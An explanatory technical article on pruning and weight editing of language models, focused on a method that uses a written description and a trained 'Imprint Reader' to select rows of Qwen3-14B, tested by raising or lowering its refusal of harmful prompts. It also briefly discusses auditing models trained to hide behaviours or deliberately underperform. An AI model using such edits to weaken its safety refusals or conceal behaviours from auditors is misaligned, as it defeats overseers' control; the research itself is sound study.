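# Removing Model Behaviours by Pruning and Weight Editing Without Task-Specific Data

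## Removing, editing and scoring weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pruning a trained network sets some of those weights to zero. Engineers have long pruned networks to make them smaller and faster, and they consider the pruning good when the network behaves almost as it did before. More recently, researchers have also zeroed weights to stop a model from doing one particular thing, such as writing insults or helping with malware, while preserving the rest of its behaviour. Weight editing means changing chosen weights to new values without ordinary retraining, and pruning is the special case in which the new value is zero. The target behaviour is whatever the person making the edit wants to remove, weaken or strengthen.

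The hard part of zeroing weights is choosing which ones, because a current language model has billions of them and their values don't show what they do. Most methods find them by running examples of the target behaviour through the model. A few newer methods start from much less, such as a sentence describing the behaviour. Many methods of both kinds rely on the same small piece of calculus.

### Weights, rows, losses and gradients

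A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in each layer is matrix multiplication, where a matrix is a rectangular grid of weights. To produce one number of its output, the layer multiplies each input number by the matching weight in one row of the grid and adds up the products. For example, a row with the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an input of (1, 3, 4) gives 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. Setting the first weight to zero changes this output to −1, while reducing it from 2 to 1.9 changes the output to 0.9. Setting the whole row to zero makes the output 0 for every input.

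A row is a natural unit to remove because it determines one coordinate of the output. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) chose rows for this reason in *Imprint Reader*. Their method, MetaEdit, uses a written description of the target behaviour to prune or edit a model, either setting a selected row to zero or shifting it by a multiple of its gradient. Other methods remove single weights, which are smaller units, or neurons, attention heads and entire layers, which are larger. A pruning fraction is the share of eligible units set to zero, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the unit, since one row can hold thousands of weights.

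The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given piece of text. For a response to a prompt, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that response. A response with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.05 has a loss of about 3. Ordinary training lowers the loss on text that the model should imitate. To remove a behaviour, the editor instead tries to raise the loss on an unwanted response.

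A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. If a weight has a gradient of −0.3, raising it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.003. Scoring is practical because one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradients of all the weights. Measuring each weight's effect directly would require deleting each one in turn and rerunning the model, which means billions of runs for a large network.

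### The removal score

Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w. If the loss were linear over that distance, it would change by −w × g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. This product is the removal score, which estimates how much the loss rises when the weight is set to zero. A row's score is the sum of the scores of its weights.

Suppose the three weights from the example have gradients of −0.3, −0.4 and 0.2 for the loss on an unwanted response.

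| Weight | Gradient | Removal score | Estimated effect of zeroing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | Loss rises, so the unwanted response becomes less likely |
| −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Loss falls, so the unwanted response becomes more likely |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Loss falls slightly |

The editor should remove only the first weight. This would raise the loss by an estimated 0.6, which multiplies the probability of the response by about 0.55. Removing either of the other two weights would make the response more likely. Zeroing the first two weights together would therefore reduce the estimated rise to 0.2, and zeroing the whole row would reduce it to 0.1. Coarser units can be less effective to remove because they combine weights that support a behaviour with weights that oppose it.

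Papers differ on the sign of the score. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score single weights in their method B-TAP (Behaviour-Targeted Attribution and Pruning) by w × g, without the minus sign, so negative scores mark the weights that support the behaviour. With the minus sign, a positive score means that the weight supports the response, but both conventions select the same weights.

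Compression methods often rank weights by size, without using gradients, and remove the smallest. In the example, this would remove the weight of 0.5 first and make the unwanted response about a tenth more likely. Size also carries no information about any particular behaviour, so the ranking would be the same whether the editor wanted to remove insults or arithmetic. Ranking by size is questionable even for compression. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) notes that small weights can matter a great deal to performance because weights interact. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) found a marked gap between removals chosen by weight size and the best single removals, which they identified by trial.

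Using unsigned scores here is a subtler mistake, since they use the gradient but discard the sign. The standard version comes from *SNIP*, in which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) multiplied each weight by an imaginary switch set to 1. They computed how fast the loss changes with the switch's value, which is w × g, and kept only the absolute value. This suited their purpose, because they were choosing which connections to *keep* in an untrained network, and a strong influence in either direction is a reason to keep a connection. In the example, however, the unsigned scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and removing the two highest-scoring weights would remove the one that does most to suppress the unwanted response.

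### Why the estimate weakens

The removal score is a linear approximation, so it ignores the curvature of the loss, which the next term in the approximation accounts for. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the estimate for a single weight as −w × g + ½ × w² × h, where h is the second derivative of the loss. For the weight of 2, the correction is 2h, so a curvature of only −0.3 would cancel the entire score of 0.6. For the weight of 0.5, the correction is h/8. The score is therefore least reliable for large weights, because removing them changes their values the most. Small shifts are safer in this respect because the loss stays close to its linear approximation over a short distance.

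Compression research often drops the first-order term. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) does so because gradients on the training data are close to zero once training has converged, and it keeps the curvature term. There is little reason to expect near-zero gradients on an unwanted response, because the model was not trained to a minimum of the loss on that text. Gradients there can be large enough for the first-order score to be useful.

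A second problem is that adding up removal scores for many weights assumes that each weight's effect doesn't depend on the others. When two weights are removed together, the approximation contains a further term, the product of both weights and their mixed second derivative. For a thousand removed weights, the sum omits 499,500 of these pair terms. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) objects to first-order scoring on this ground, because the weights of a network are strongly coupled. In the simplest case, two weights do the same job. Removing either one changes almost nothing, so both get low scores, but removing both stops the network from doing that job.

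Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured the error in such sums, though for much larger units than weights. They divided four language models into groups, mostly of two neighbouring layers, and tested every combination up to a limit, about 53,000 pruned models. They compared the loss increase from removing several groups together with the sum of the increases from removing each alone. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap was 21% of the loss increase when two groups were missing and 50% when six were. In the larger Qwen3-14B, it was 11% with two and 22% with four. The errors went in both directions. Removing ordinary groups close to each other raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate increases. Removing a few critical groups, mostly near the start of the network, raised it by much less than the sum, because removing one of them already damages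 the model so badly that removing another adds little loss.

These percentages should not be applied to single weights, because Su and colleagues summed measured losses rather than first-order estimates, and they removed whole layers, which are far larger. With single weights, the sum probably also becomes less accurate as more are removed.

The usual remedy is to prune in steps and score again after each one. Molchanov and colleagues found that the importance of the remaining units changed during pruning, and they typically removed about 2% of the original units at a time, with further training in between. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports a similar effect in Mistral-7B. Removing the least relevant block, measuring again and repeating until a quarter of the blocks were gone produced a different model from removing a quarter at once,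 at least when relevance was measured by the effect on accuracy. One-shot removal takes less computation and is easier to justify when the number of weights is tiny. With either method, the scores only identify candidates for removal. Testing whether the choice mattered requires running the pruned model and comparing it with a control from which the same number of comparable units has been removed at random.

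### Sparing weights that other behaviour needs

A weight with a high removal score for harmful responses may also help the model write grammatical English, so removing the highest-scoring weights can stop the behaviour by breaking the model. The common safeguard is set-difference selection, which requires a second collection of text, the preservation set, showing behaviour that should survive. Orgad and colleagues rank all weights by how much they support the target behaviour and take the top fraction q. They then rank all weights by importance on the preservation set and take the top fraction p. Finally, they zero the weights that are in the first group but not the second.

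With ten weights, q = 30% and p = 20%, the target list might contain weights 1, 4 and 7, and the preservation list weights 4 and 9. The method zeroes weights 1 and 7 but spares weight 4 because it is on both lists. This removes 20% of the weights, not 30%, so q alone does not determine the pruning fraction. If every weight on the target list were also on the preservation list, the method would remove nothing.

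Orgad and colleagues use signed scores for the target list and unsigned ones for the preservation list. The sign matters for the target because the editor wants to shift that behaviour in a particular direction. The editor wants everything else to stay the same, so a weight with a strong effect in either direction deserves protection.

The preservation set protects only the capabilities that its examples exercise. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) pruned weights that support sycophancy, here meaning a model's deference to a user's false beliefs. The models largely kept their performance on standard benchmarks but became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, a change that a benchmark average would not have revealed.

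Two earlier experiments showed that removing a small part of a language model could weaken a chosen behaviour. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) represented GPT-2 Small as a graph of 158 components with 11,611 connections. They gave each connection an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and trained these strengths on ordinary web pages and toxic forum posts, with a penalty for every connection cut. This removed only 12 connections. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567, while the loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280. Fine-tuning on the same objective reduced toxicity on those prompts to 0.008, but raised the loss on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage from 4.617 to 7.402. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove the ability to write code by deleting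 neurons, the intermediate units inside a layer. They scored each neuron by dividing its average activity on code by its average activity on general text, deleted the top 2% of neurons in the feed-forward layers, and repeated both steps 50 times. In the OPT model with 6.7 billion weights, when accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%.

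The ratio that Pochinkov and Schoots used can select different neurons from a set difference. It favours neurons that are specific to the target, even weak ones, whereas a set difference starts from neurons that matter a lot to the target. For example, if one neuron has an activity of 0.9 on code and 0.6 on general text, and another has 0.1 and 0.02, their ratios are 1.5 and 5. The ratio method would remove the second neuron first, although it is nine times less active on code. A set difference would probably leave the second neuron alone because it would not make the target list. The first neuron would make that list, and its rank for general text would then determine whether it was removed.

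### Degrees of working without data

Both of these early methods needed text that showed the behaviour. Here, task-specific data means prompts, responses or images that show the target behaviour or come from the task used to evaluate the edit. Methods can do without such data to different degrees, and the table is ordered from the least information to the most.

| What the method receives | Does this identify a target behaviour? | Task-specific data? |
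|---|---|---|
| The model's weights alone | No | No |
| General text, not chosen for the behaviour | Not by itself | No |
| The name of a concept | Yes, in a word or phrase | No |
| A written description of the behaviour | Yes, in a sentence | No |
| A few labelled pairs, with and without the behaviour | Yes, by example | Yes, a little |
| Full sets of examples | Yes, by example | Yes |

The distinction between the fourth row and the fifth is not sharp. MetaEdit takes a sentence as its target, but it computes gradients on a specially trained copy of the model. Chen and colleagues trained that copy on weight changes they had produced from question-and-answer examples of thousands of facts and behaviours. The method therefore depends on examples, though they were used at an earlier stage and did not have to come from the task at hand. Someone who tunes the pruning fraction by trying several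 values on prompts that elicit the behaviour has used task-specific data, even if the scoring step required none.

The first row of the table needs explaining because "data-free pruning" is an established phrase that usually means something other than removing behaviours without task-specific data. In *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) present Gate-Norm, which uses only the weights to select attention sublayers to remove from a language model. An attention sublayer lets each word draw on the other words in the text, and two of its matrices, the query and key weights, determine how much it draws on each of them. Gate-Norm multiplies the query matrix by the transposed key matrix, squares all entries of the product, adds them up and takes the square root. A small result means that every word draws on all the others almost equally. Saikumar and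 Varghese argue that such a sublayer contributes almost nothing, and they switch off the sublayers with the smallest values.

The method scored a 40-layer LLaMA model with 13 billion weights in less than a second. With 8 to 16 of the 40 attention sublayers removed, the model ran up to 1.3 times as fast, and its average accuracy on seven standard tests stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original.

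Gate-Norm has no input for a target behaviour. It produces one ranking per model, whether the user wants to remove toxic language or coding ability, and it succeeds when the model's behaviour stays the same. Removing one behaviour and not another requires some information about that behaviour from outside the weights, and a name or a sentence is about the least that could be enough.

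## The Imprint Reader: a model trained to describe weight updates

With examples of the target behaviour, a removal score can use the loss on an unwanted response. A written description is harder to use, because an ordinary model's loss on the sentence "I refuse harmful requests" measures how likely the model is to write that sentence, which may have little to do with whether it refuses such requests. To link descriptions to behaviour, Chen and colleagues changed copies of Qwen3-14B, an open language model with about 14 billion weights, in thousands of known ways and trained the Imprint Reader to describe each change. If this works, a sentence about a behaviour becomes more likely when the weights change in the way that produces the behaviour, and the sentence's gradient should then identify the weights involved.

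### From a weight change to a sentence

Training runs in episodes, each about one fact or one habit. For example, the habit might be ending every answer with a question. A temporary copy of Qwen3-14B trains for 64 steps on eight exchanges in which the answer ends that way. The update is the difference between the copy's weights before and after those steps.

The update is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model that takes little compute. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product BA to W. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix W has 25 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 5,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,000, so training adjusts only 160,000 numbers. Chen and colleagues picked the rank of each update pseudorandomly from 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256.

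They then freeze the update and mount it on the Reader, which means adding it to the Reader's weights. The Reader also started as a copy of Qwen3-14B, so every number in the update has a matching weight. With the update in place, the Reader receives a general request such as "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced", and the loss is

L = −log p(k | m, θ_R + Δθ_k),

where k is the correct description, m is the request, θ_R stands for the Reader's weights and Δθ_k for the update. The gradient of this loss adjusts only the Reader's weights. Chen and colleagues remove the update before making that adjustment, and the next episode mounts a different one.

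The Reader never receives the eight exchanges. The requests come from a pool of 224. Chen and colleagues call them anchor-free because the choice of request is statistically independent of the fact or habit. Within an episode, the update is therefore the Reader's only source of information about what the copy learned.

A general request might not bring this information out. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that a LoRA update has no effect on inputs at right angles to the directions it responds to. An update learned from exchanges about cooking might therefore have little effect when the model processes a question about its own training. The Reader's training can probably compensate by changing the internal numbers that the request produces, so that more updates respond to them.

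Mounting also avoids a problem for methods that take the LoRA matrices as input. Infinitely many pairs of B and A have the same product, so *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) first converts each update to a standard form. It then predicts the adapter's attributes and performance without running the base model. *W2T* does not handle written descriptions of new behaviours, which MetaEdit needs.

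### The facts and habits

Chen and colleagues collected the facts by having another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extract self-contained statements from eight question sets in science, reasoning and general knowledge. Of the 14,851 candidates, 9,148 passed an audit. Each had eight rewordings of its question and answer. They then kept only the facts whose questions Qwen3-14B could not answer before the 64 training steps but could answer afterwards.

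The habits started as a catalogue of 10,000 written specifications in seven categories, including reasoning workflow, decision preference and persona. A language model helped write eight demonstrations of each habit. In each demonstration, the user's request could not hint at the habit, and the response had to show the habit without naming it. Of the 9,973 habits that passed these checks, 495 failed a test of whether the update produced the behaviour.

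The two screens rule out the simplest explanation for a failed description, that the copy had learned nothing. Chen and colleagues trained the Reader on 8,592 updates of each type and set aside another 100 of each for testing. All later experiments used the checkpoint from step 2,800, when the Reader had been trained on each update about eight times.

### Empty and random updates

A model trained only on real updates would learn to describe something every time. Chen and colleagues therefore added two controls, in which the mounted update is either zero or random noise. In both cases, the correct answer is that the model has learned no new fact or habit. Each batch of 64 episodes contained 24 facts, 24 habits, 8 zero updates and 8 random ones.

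The losses on both controls fell quickly, which is unsurprising because the correct answers follow a nearly fixed pattern. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the Reader correctly abstains on new controls. The controls also omit the case that matters most in practice, a real update that the Reader cannot decipher. Every real update in training was paired with a specific description, so the training data had no examples of abstaining on one.

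### Descriptions of new updates

For each of the 200 test updates, the Reader generated 100 descriptions. A separate language model judged whether each one stated the complete fact or habit, allowing paraphrases but not partial answers. At least one description passed for 2% of the knowledge updates and 16% of the behaviour updates.

These are low figures for 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not report the success rate for a single attempt, and it can't be calculated from these figures. For behaviour updates, the average could be anywhere from 0.16%, if each of the 16 successful updates had one correct description, to 16%, if all 100 descriptions of each were correct. The knowledge result comes from two successful updates, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

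With a hundred attempts, some descriptions may also match by chance, at least when the target is a habit, because a plausible guess about tone or caution might fit many habits. The natural check is to mount the wrong update, generate another 100 descriptions and count how many match the original target. Chen and colleagues do not report this check. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) shows the same problem in a simpler method, which looks for vocabulary words in the main directions of LoRA updates, some of them trained on a text game. For every update, most of the game's command words ranked first in some layer and direction, so finding a command word at the top did not distinguish one update from another.

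### The swap test

Chen and colleagues did run a wrong-update check on the loss, which is more directly relevant to MetaEdit because MetaEdit uses the loss and does not use free descriptions. They measured the Reader's loss on the correct description of each test update under three conditions: with the matching update mounted, with no update mounted, and with an update built for a different item of the same type. Four requests for each of the 200 items gave 800 comparisons.

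The matching update lowered the loss by 0.2227 nats per token compared with no update, and by 0.1255 compared with the wrong update. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Over a 20-token description, the difference between the matching and wrong updates adds up to 2.5 nats, which makes the description about 12 times as likely with the matching update. This difference was positive at all 12 checkpoints tested, so the Reader extracts something specific from the updates.

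The wrong update also helped, by the remaining 0.0972 nats, so about 44% of the gain over no update came from mounting any real update of the right type. Training on the controls may partly explain this. It taught the Reader to respond to an empty update by saying that nothing had changed, which should make every specific description less likely when no update is present.

Even the specific 56% may partly reflect the Reader recognising an update's general topic. The wrong update came from a random item of the same type, so it usually concerned a different subject. A Reader that could tell only that an update concerned chemistry would do better with the matching update than with one about history. A harder test would swap updates between similar facts or similar habits. Chen and colleagues also pooled facts and habits, so the average does not show whether the effect was equally strong for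 both.

### Two earlier ways of describing weight differences

The Reader builds on a method from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned models to bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained one additional LoRA, called an adapter, that makes any of the tuned models answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On 100 new topics, the answers scored between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, depending on the base model. When another model guessed the topic from the tuned models' answers to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored between 1.4 and 2.1.

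A second adapter, trained on updates made from news stories, recovered the underlying headline with scores of 4.2 and 4.6 on two models. Neither adapter worked on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, where 1 is the lowest possible score. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none right in 100 tests on each of five models.

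Chen and colleagues present the Reader as an inversion of this approach because it adds the update to the describing model instead of attaching an adapter to the tuned one. Goel and colleagues show that the two procedures are arithmetically equivalent, since both add the same update and the same adapter to the same base model. Chen and colleagues' new contributions are to train all of the Reader's weights, include specific facts and controls, and use its gradients for editing.

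In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to broaden the earlier method. They fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories, including quirks, harmful role-play and deliberate underperformance, and trained a single adapter across several categories at once. A second training stage rewarded accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones. They tested the adapter for Llama-3.3-70B on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. An auditing agent with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

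They also trained adapters for Qwen3-14B, the Reader's own base model. On new behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct answers rose from 20.5% with one training category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, which contains unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, it rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. When there was nothing specific to find, the adapters also invented behaviours, usually ones from their training set. Chen and colleagues' controls are meant to correct this fault.

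Set beside 64.4% for single answers, the Reader's 16% in 100 attempts looks very poor, but the tasks differ in several ways.

| | Goel and colleagues | Shenoy and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates available for training | 4,660 topics; 8,760 headlines | 682 behaviours | 8,592 facts and 8,592 habits |
| Examples behind each update | 270 for a topic, 100 for a headline | Mostly hundreds to thousands | 8 |
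| What they train | A LoRA adapter | A LoRA adapter | All weights of the Reader |
| Standard for a correct description | Similarity from 1 to 5 | Same category of behaviour | Complete fact or habit |

Under Shenoy and colleagues' much looser standard, a model that underperforms on number theory passes if it reports underperforming on mathematics. Some of their questions also name the kind of task involved, a hint that Chen and colleagues do not allow. Eight examples probably also affect the model less than several hundred do. The results do not show how much of the gap each difference explains.

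### Why a poor describer may still give useful gradients

To generate a description of an update, the Reader has to find one correct sentence among an enormous number of possible ones. MetaEdit supplies the sentence and only has to find which weight changes would make it more likely. Shenoy and colleagues have evidence that this kind of task is easier. They trained an adapter on both yes-or-no and open questions, and it judged whether a named behaviour was correct with over 90% accuracy. That adapter was trained on such questions with a much larger model, so the figure does not apply to the Reader. But the swap test also suggests that the task is easier, because the Reader's loss contains information about updates that the Reader mostly cannot describe.

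Mounting an update adds it to the Reader's weights, so raising a weight from 2 to 2.01 has the same effect as leaving it at 2 and mounting an update of 0.01 in that position. The gradient of a sentence's loss with respect to the Reader's weights is therefore also its gradient with respect to a mounted update, evaluated at an update of zero. Because the Reader began as a copy of Qwen3-14B, each entry in this gradient corresponds to a weight in the original model. Chen and colleagues can therefore use the gradient directly to choose rows in the original model or shift them.

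There are three reasons for caution. First, Chen and colleagues adjusted all the Reader's weights over 2,800 steps, so a weight in the same position may no longer have quite the same function in both models. Second, the swap test measured the loss for complete updates from 64 steps of training, whereas MetaEdit uses the slope of the loss at zero, which need not point towards such an update. Third, the gradient is the same one that would train the Reader to write the sentence, so part of it may help produce certain words and have nothing to do with the behaviour they describe. Only an intervention on the original model can show whether enough of the useful part remains. The best sign that it does is that pruning with the Reader's gradients shifted refusal in the two intended directions, while pruning with gradients from the unmodified Qwen3-14B did not.

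MetaEdit also uses the Reader for a slightly different task from the one it was trained on. The Reader learned from changes that training had just introduced, but Qwen3-14B already tends to refuse harmful requests. Shenoy and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on adapters, using two hidden behaviours. The adapters described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when these were introduced after adapter training, but in only 8% and 10% when they had been in the base model all along. Some of the ability therefore carries over to existing behaviour, but the rate fell by more than half in both cases.

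### How far the method does without data

Targeting a new behaviour requires only a sentence, but the Reader was trained on 17,184 weight updates built from 137,472 question-and-answer pairs. Building all the updates once takes about 1.1 million training steps. For a single target behaviour, collecting a few hundred examples would be far less work than training the Reader.

Such updates can be cheap to compute. Goel and colleagues report that one topic update for Qwen3-4B takes 29 seconds on one H100 graphics processor and costs about 1.6 US cents. At that rate, all 4,660 cost roughly $75. These figures exclude generating the text and training the adapter, and updates for a 14-billion-weight model would probably cost more. The expense makes most sense for someone who expects to try many target descriptions on the same model. A different base model would need its own Reader, because the gradients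 are useful only where the two models' weights correspond.

The Reader's training examples may also be closer to the later targets than Chen and colleagues' phrase "without target-task training data" implies. One of the seven categories of habits is reasoning workflow, and some of the thousands of training habits may well resemble those that Chen and colleagues later used MetaEdit to give Qwen3-14B, which were setting intermediate goals and checking its results. A stricter test would be to remove every related habit from the catalogue, retrain the Reader and repeat the edit. This test is worth running because Goel and colleagues' adapters failed almost completely outside their own task, although the Reader's training was far more varied than theirs.

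## Pruning Qwen3-14B from a written description of refusal

Chen and colleagues tested whether the Reader's gradients identify the right weights by using them to change how often Qwen3-14B refuses harmful requests. They wrote one description of a model that keeps its safety boundaries and another of a model that relaxes them. They then computed the gradient of each description on the Reader and used each gradient to choose which rows of the original Qwen3-14B to zero. The refusal rate rose with the first description and fell slightly with the second. This is the main evidence that a written description can guide pruning, but the published formula predicts the opposite direction for both changes.

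### From a description to a list of rows

Both descriptions are written as reports on an update. The safety description begins "The update taught me to refuse unsafe or dangerous requests". It also covers keeping clear boundaries, helping with harmless requests and avoiding over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The other describes a model more willing to comply.

MetaEdit gives the Reader one of the general requests from its training, with no update mounted, and computes

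g_b = ∇[−log p(b | m, θ_R)],

where b is the description, and m and θ_R are again the request and the Reader's weights. The eligible units are 2,088,960 rows, which belong to the four matrices of each attention sublayer and the three of each feed-forward sublayer.

The first stage of selection uses only the size of the gradient. For each row, MetaEdit squares the gradients of its weights, adds them up, takes the square root and converts the result to a percentile among all rows. Some rows have large gradients for almost any sentence, so a high percentile alone does not tie a row to refusal. MetaEdit therefore also computes gradients for three kinds of control sentence, about over-refusal, no change and random changes. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting ranking only in words, but a formula from their mathematics experiment, which they present as an extension of it, implies

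s = P_target × [1 − max(P_over-refusal, P_no-change, P_random)],

where each P is a percentile between 0 and 1. Consider a row with a percentile of 0.95 for the target and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.35 for the controls. Its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A row at 0.99 for the target but 0.98 for over-refusal scores only 0.02. One high control percentile is therefore enough to exclude a row, however large its gradient for the target.

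This works like a graded version of set-difference selection, with control sentences in place of a preservation set. But the protection is narrower because none of the control sentences concerns arithmetic or grammar. A row necessary for these abilities is protected only if it happens to have a large gradient for one of the controls.

MetaEdit keeps the 50,000 rows with the highest scores, about 2.4% of those eligible. The second stage multiplies each weight in a row of the original model by its gradient on the Reader and adds up the products:

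D = ⟨θ₀[r], g_b[r]⟩,

where θ₀[r] is row r of the original Qwen3-14B and g_b[r] is the matching part of the gradient. MetaEdit then sets the rows with the most negative D to zero, all at once and without any further training. Chen and colleagues tried 209, 1,044, 2,089 and 10,445 rows, which correspond to pruning fractions of 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% of the eligible rows. Each set contains the smaller ones, and the largest takes about a fifth of the 50,000 candidates.

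### The refusal test

The test used 1,253 harmful prompts from four public collections: 520 from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, 313 from StrongReject and 100 from JailbreakBench. The models had no system prompt and generated up to 1,024 tokens with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. Chen and colleagues removed any reasoning that came before the answer, then used fixed keyword patterns to classify the answer as a refusal, a non-refusal or garbled text.

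They give exact rates only for the largest pruning fraction, 0.5%.

| Model | Refusals among harmful prompts | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 57.9% | |
| Pruned under the safety description | 64.1% | About 78 more refusals |
| Pruned under the opposite description | 55.4% | About 31 fewer refusals |

The opposite description is used here only to test whether the direction of the change in refusal depends on the description. If removing any 10,445 rows made the model more cautious, refusal would have risen under both descriptions. The effect on safety is modest, since the model pruned under the safety description still refused fewer than two-thirds of the harmful prompts.

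### The sign problem

D uses the gradient of a loss, so it is a removal score with its sign reversed. Zeroing a row with a D of −0.3 should raise the loss on the description by about 0.3, which multiplies the description's probability by about 0.74. Pruning the rows with the most negative D therefore removes those that contribute most to the description's probability. If the behaviour follows the description, pruning under the safety description should make the model refuse less, and pruning under the opposite description should make it refuse more. In both cases, the measured refusal rates moved in the opposite direction.

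Chen and colleagues describe the two shifts as intended and do not comment on the sign. Their description of the code release does not clarify the sign either, because it lists data-preparation scripts, changes to the training software and reference training settings, but no pruning code.

The simplest explanation is that the pruning code used the gradient of the log-probability instead of the loss, which would flip every sign. The most negative values would then mark the rows that work against the description, and removing those should increase refusal under the safety description, as it did. The error would have to be confined to pruning, because the formula for the paper's later edits correctly subtracts the gradient to lower the loss.

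The safety description's wording suggests another explanation, since 17 of its 31 words are about answering harmless requests and not over-refusing. The loss sums over all the words, so some of the selected rows may support this part of the description. Removing them could make the model less helpful in general, and a less helpful model would probably refuse harmful requests more often too. This would explain the rise in refusal without any slip. It would not explain the fall under the opposite description, which has no such part, but that fall is small enough to be chance.

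A third possibility is that the linear estimate is inaccurate, because zeroing 10,445 rows at once is a large change. D also combines the original model's weights with gradients from the Reader, so it is not exactly the removal score for either model. But a poor estimate would be more likely to obscure the difference between the two descriptions than to reverse it.

The missing test is to prune with the opposite sign at the same budget, by zeroing the 10,445 rows with the most *positive* D from the same 50,000 candidates. If refusal then fell under the safety description, D would carry information about direction, and only its sign would need explaining. If refusal instead rose to about 64% again, the second stage of selection would make no difference, and the increase would have to come from the choice of candidates.

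A check that needs less compute would be to zero the selected rows in the Reader and measure its loss on the description again. A higher loss would mean the formula works as printed and the description and the behaviour move in opposite directions. A lower loss would suggest a mistake or a failed estimate.

The choice of sign also affects how strongly the result supports the word "intended". If two descriptions lead to different refusal rates, and reversing the sign reverses the difference, a researcher who tried both signs would always find one that gives the intended order. Chen and colleagues state that they fixed the strengths of their later edits before testing, but they do not say this about the sign or the number of candidates in this experiment. They also call the signed conditions "new", which suggests that they had previously selected rows in some other way. Until someone explains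 the sign, it is safer to claim only that the two descriptions led to different refusal rates.

### How much could be chance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate s measured on n independent prompts as √(s(1 − s)/n). With 1,253 prompts, this is about 1.4 percentage points for each of the three refusal rates. When two rates come from independent samples, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is just under 2 points here.

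| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety description and original | +6.2 | 1.95 | 3.2 | +2.4 to +10.0 |
| Opposite description and original | −2.5 | 1.98 | 1.3 | −6.4 to +1.4 |
| Safety and opposite descriptions | +8.7 | 1.95 | 4.5 | +4.9 to +12.5 |

Given these figures, the rise under the safety description is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall under the opposite description could easily be. The difference between the two pruned models is the clearest of the three results.

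Chen and colleagues tested four pruning fractions with two descriptions, so they made eight comparisons with the original model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for multiple comparisons whenever a study compares more than two models. A difference of at least 3.2 standard errors arises by chance about 1.4 times in 1,000. Multiplying that probability by eight, the simplest and strictest correction, gives about 1%, so the rise remains statistically significant.

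The calculation above assumes that the three rates came from different prompts, but all three models answered the same ones. Miller recommends comparing such models question by question, because this removes the variation that comes from some prompts being easier to refuse than others. Only prompts whose classification changed then add to the uncertainty. If the pruned model stopped refusing 31 prompts and started refusing none, the standard error would be about 0.4 points and the fall would almost certainly be real. If it stopped refusing 170 and started refusing 139, the net loss would still be 31 refusals, but the standard error would be 1.4 points and the result would remain inconclusive. The fall is statistically significant if fewer than about 250 prompts changed classification. Chen and colleagues must have this number, since they classified every response, but they report only the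 overall rates.

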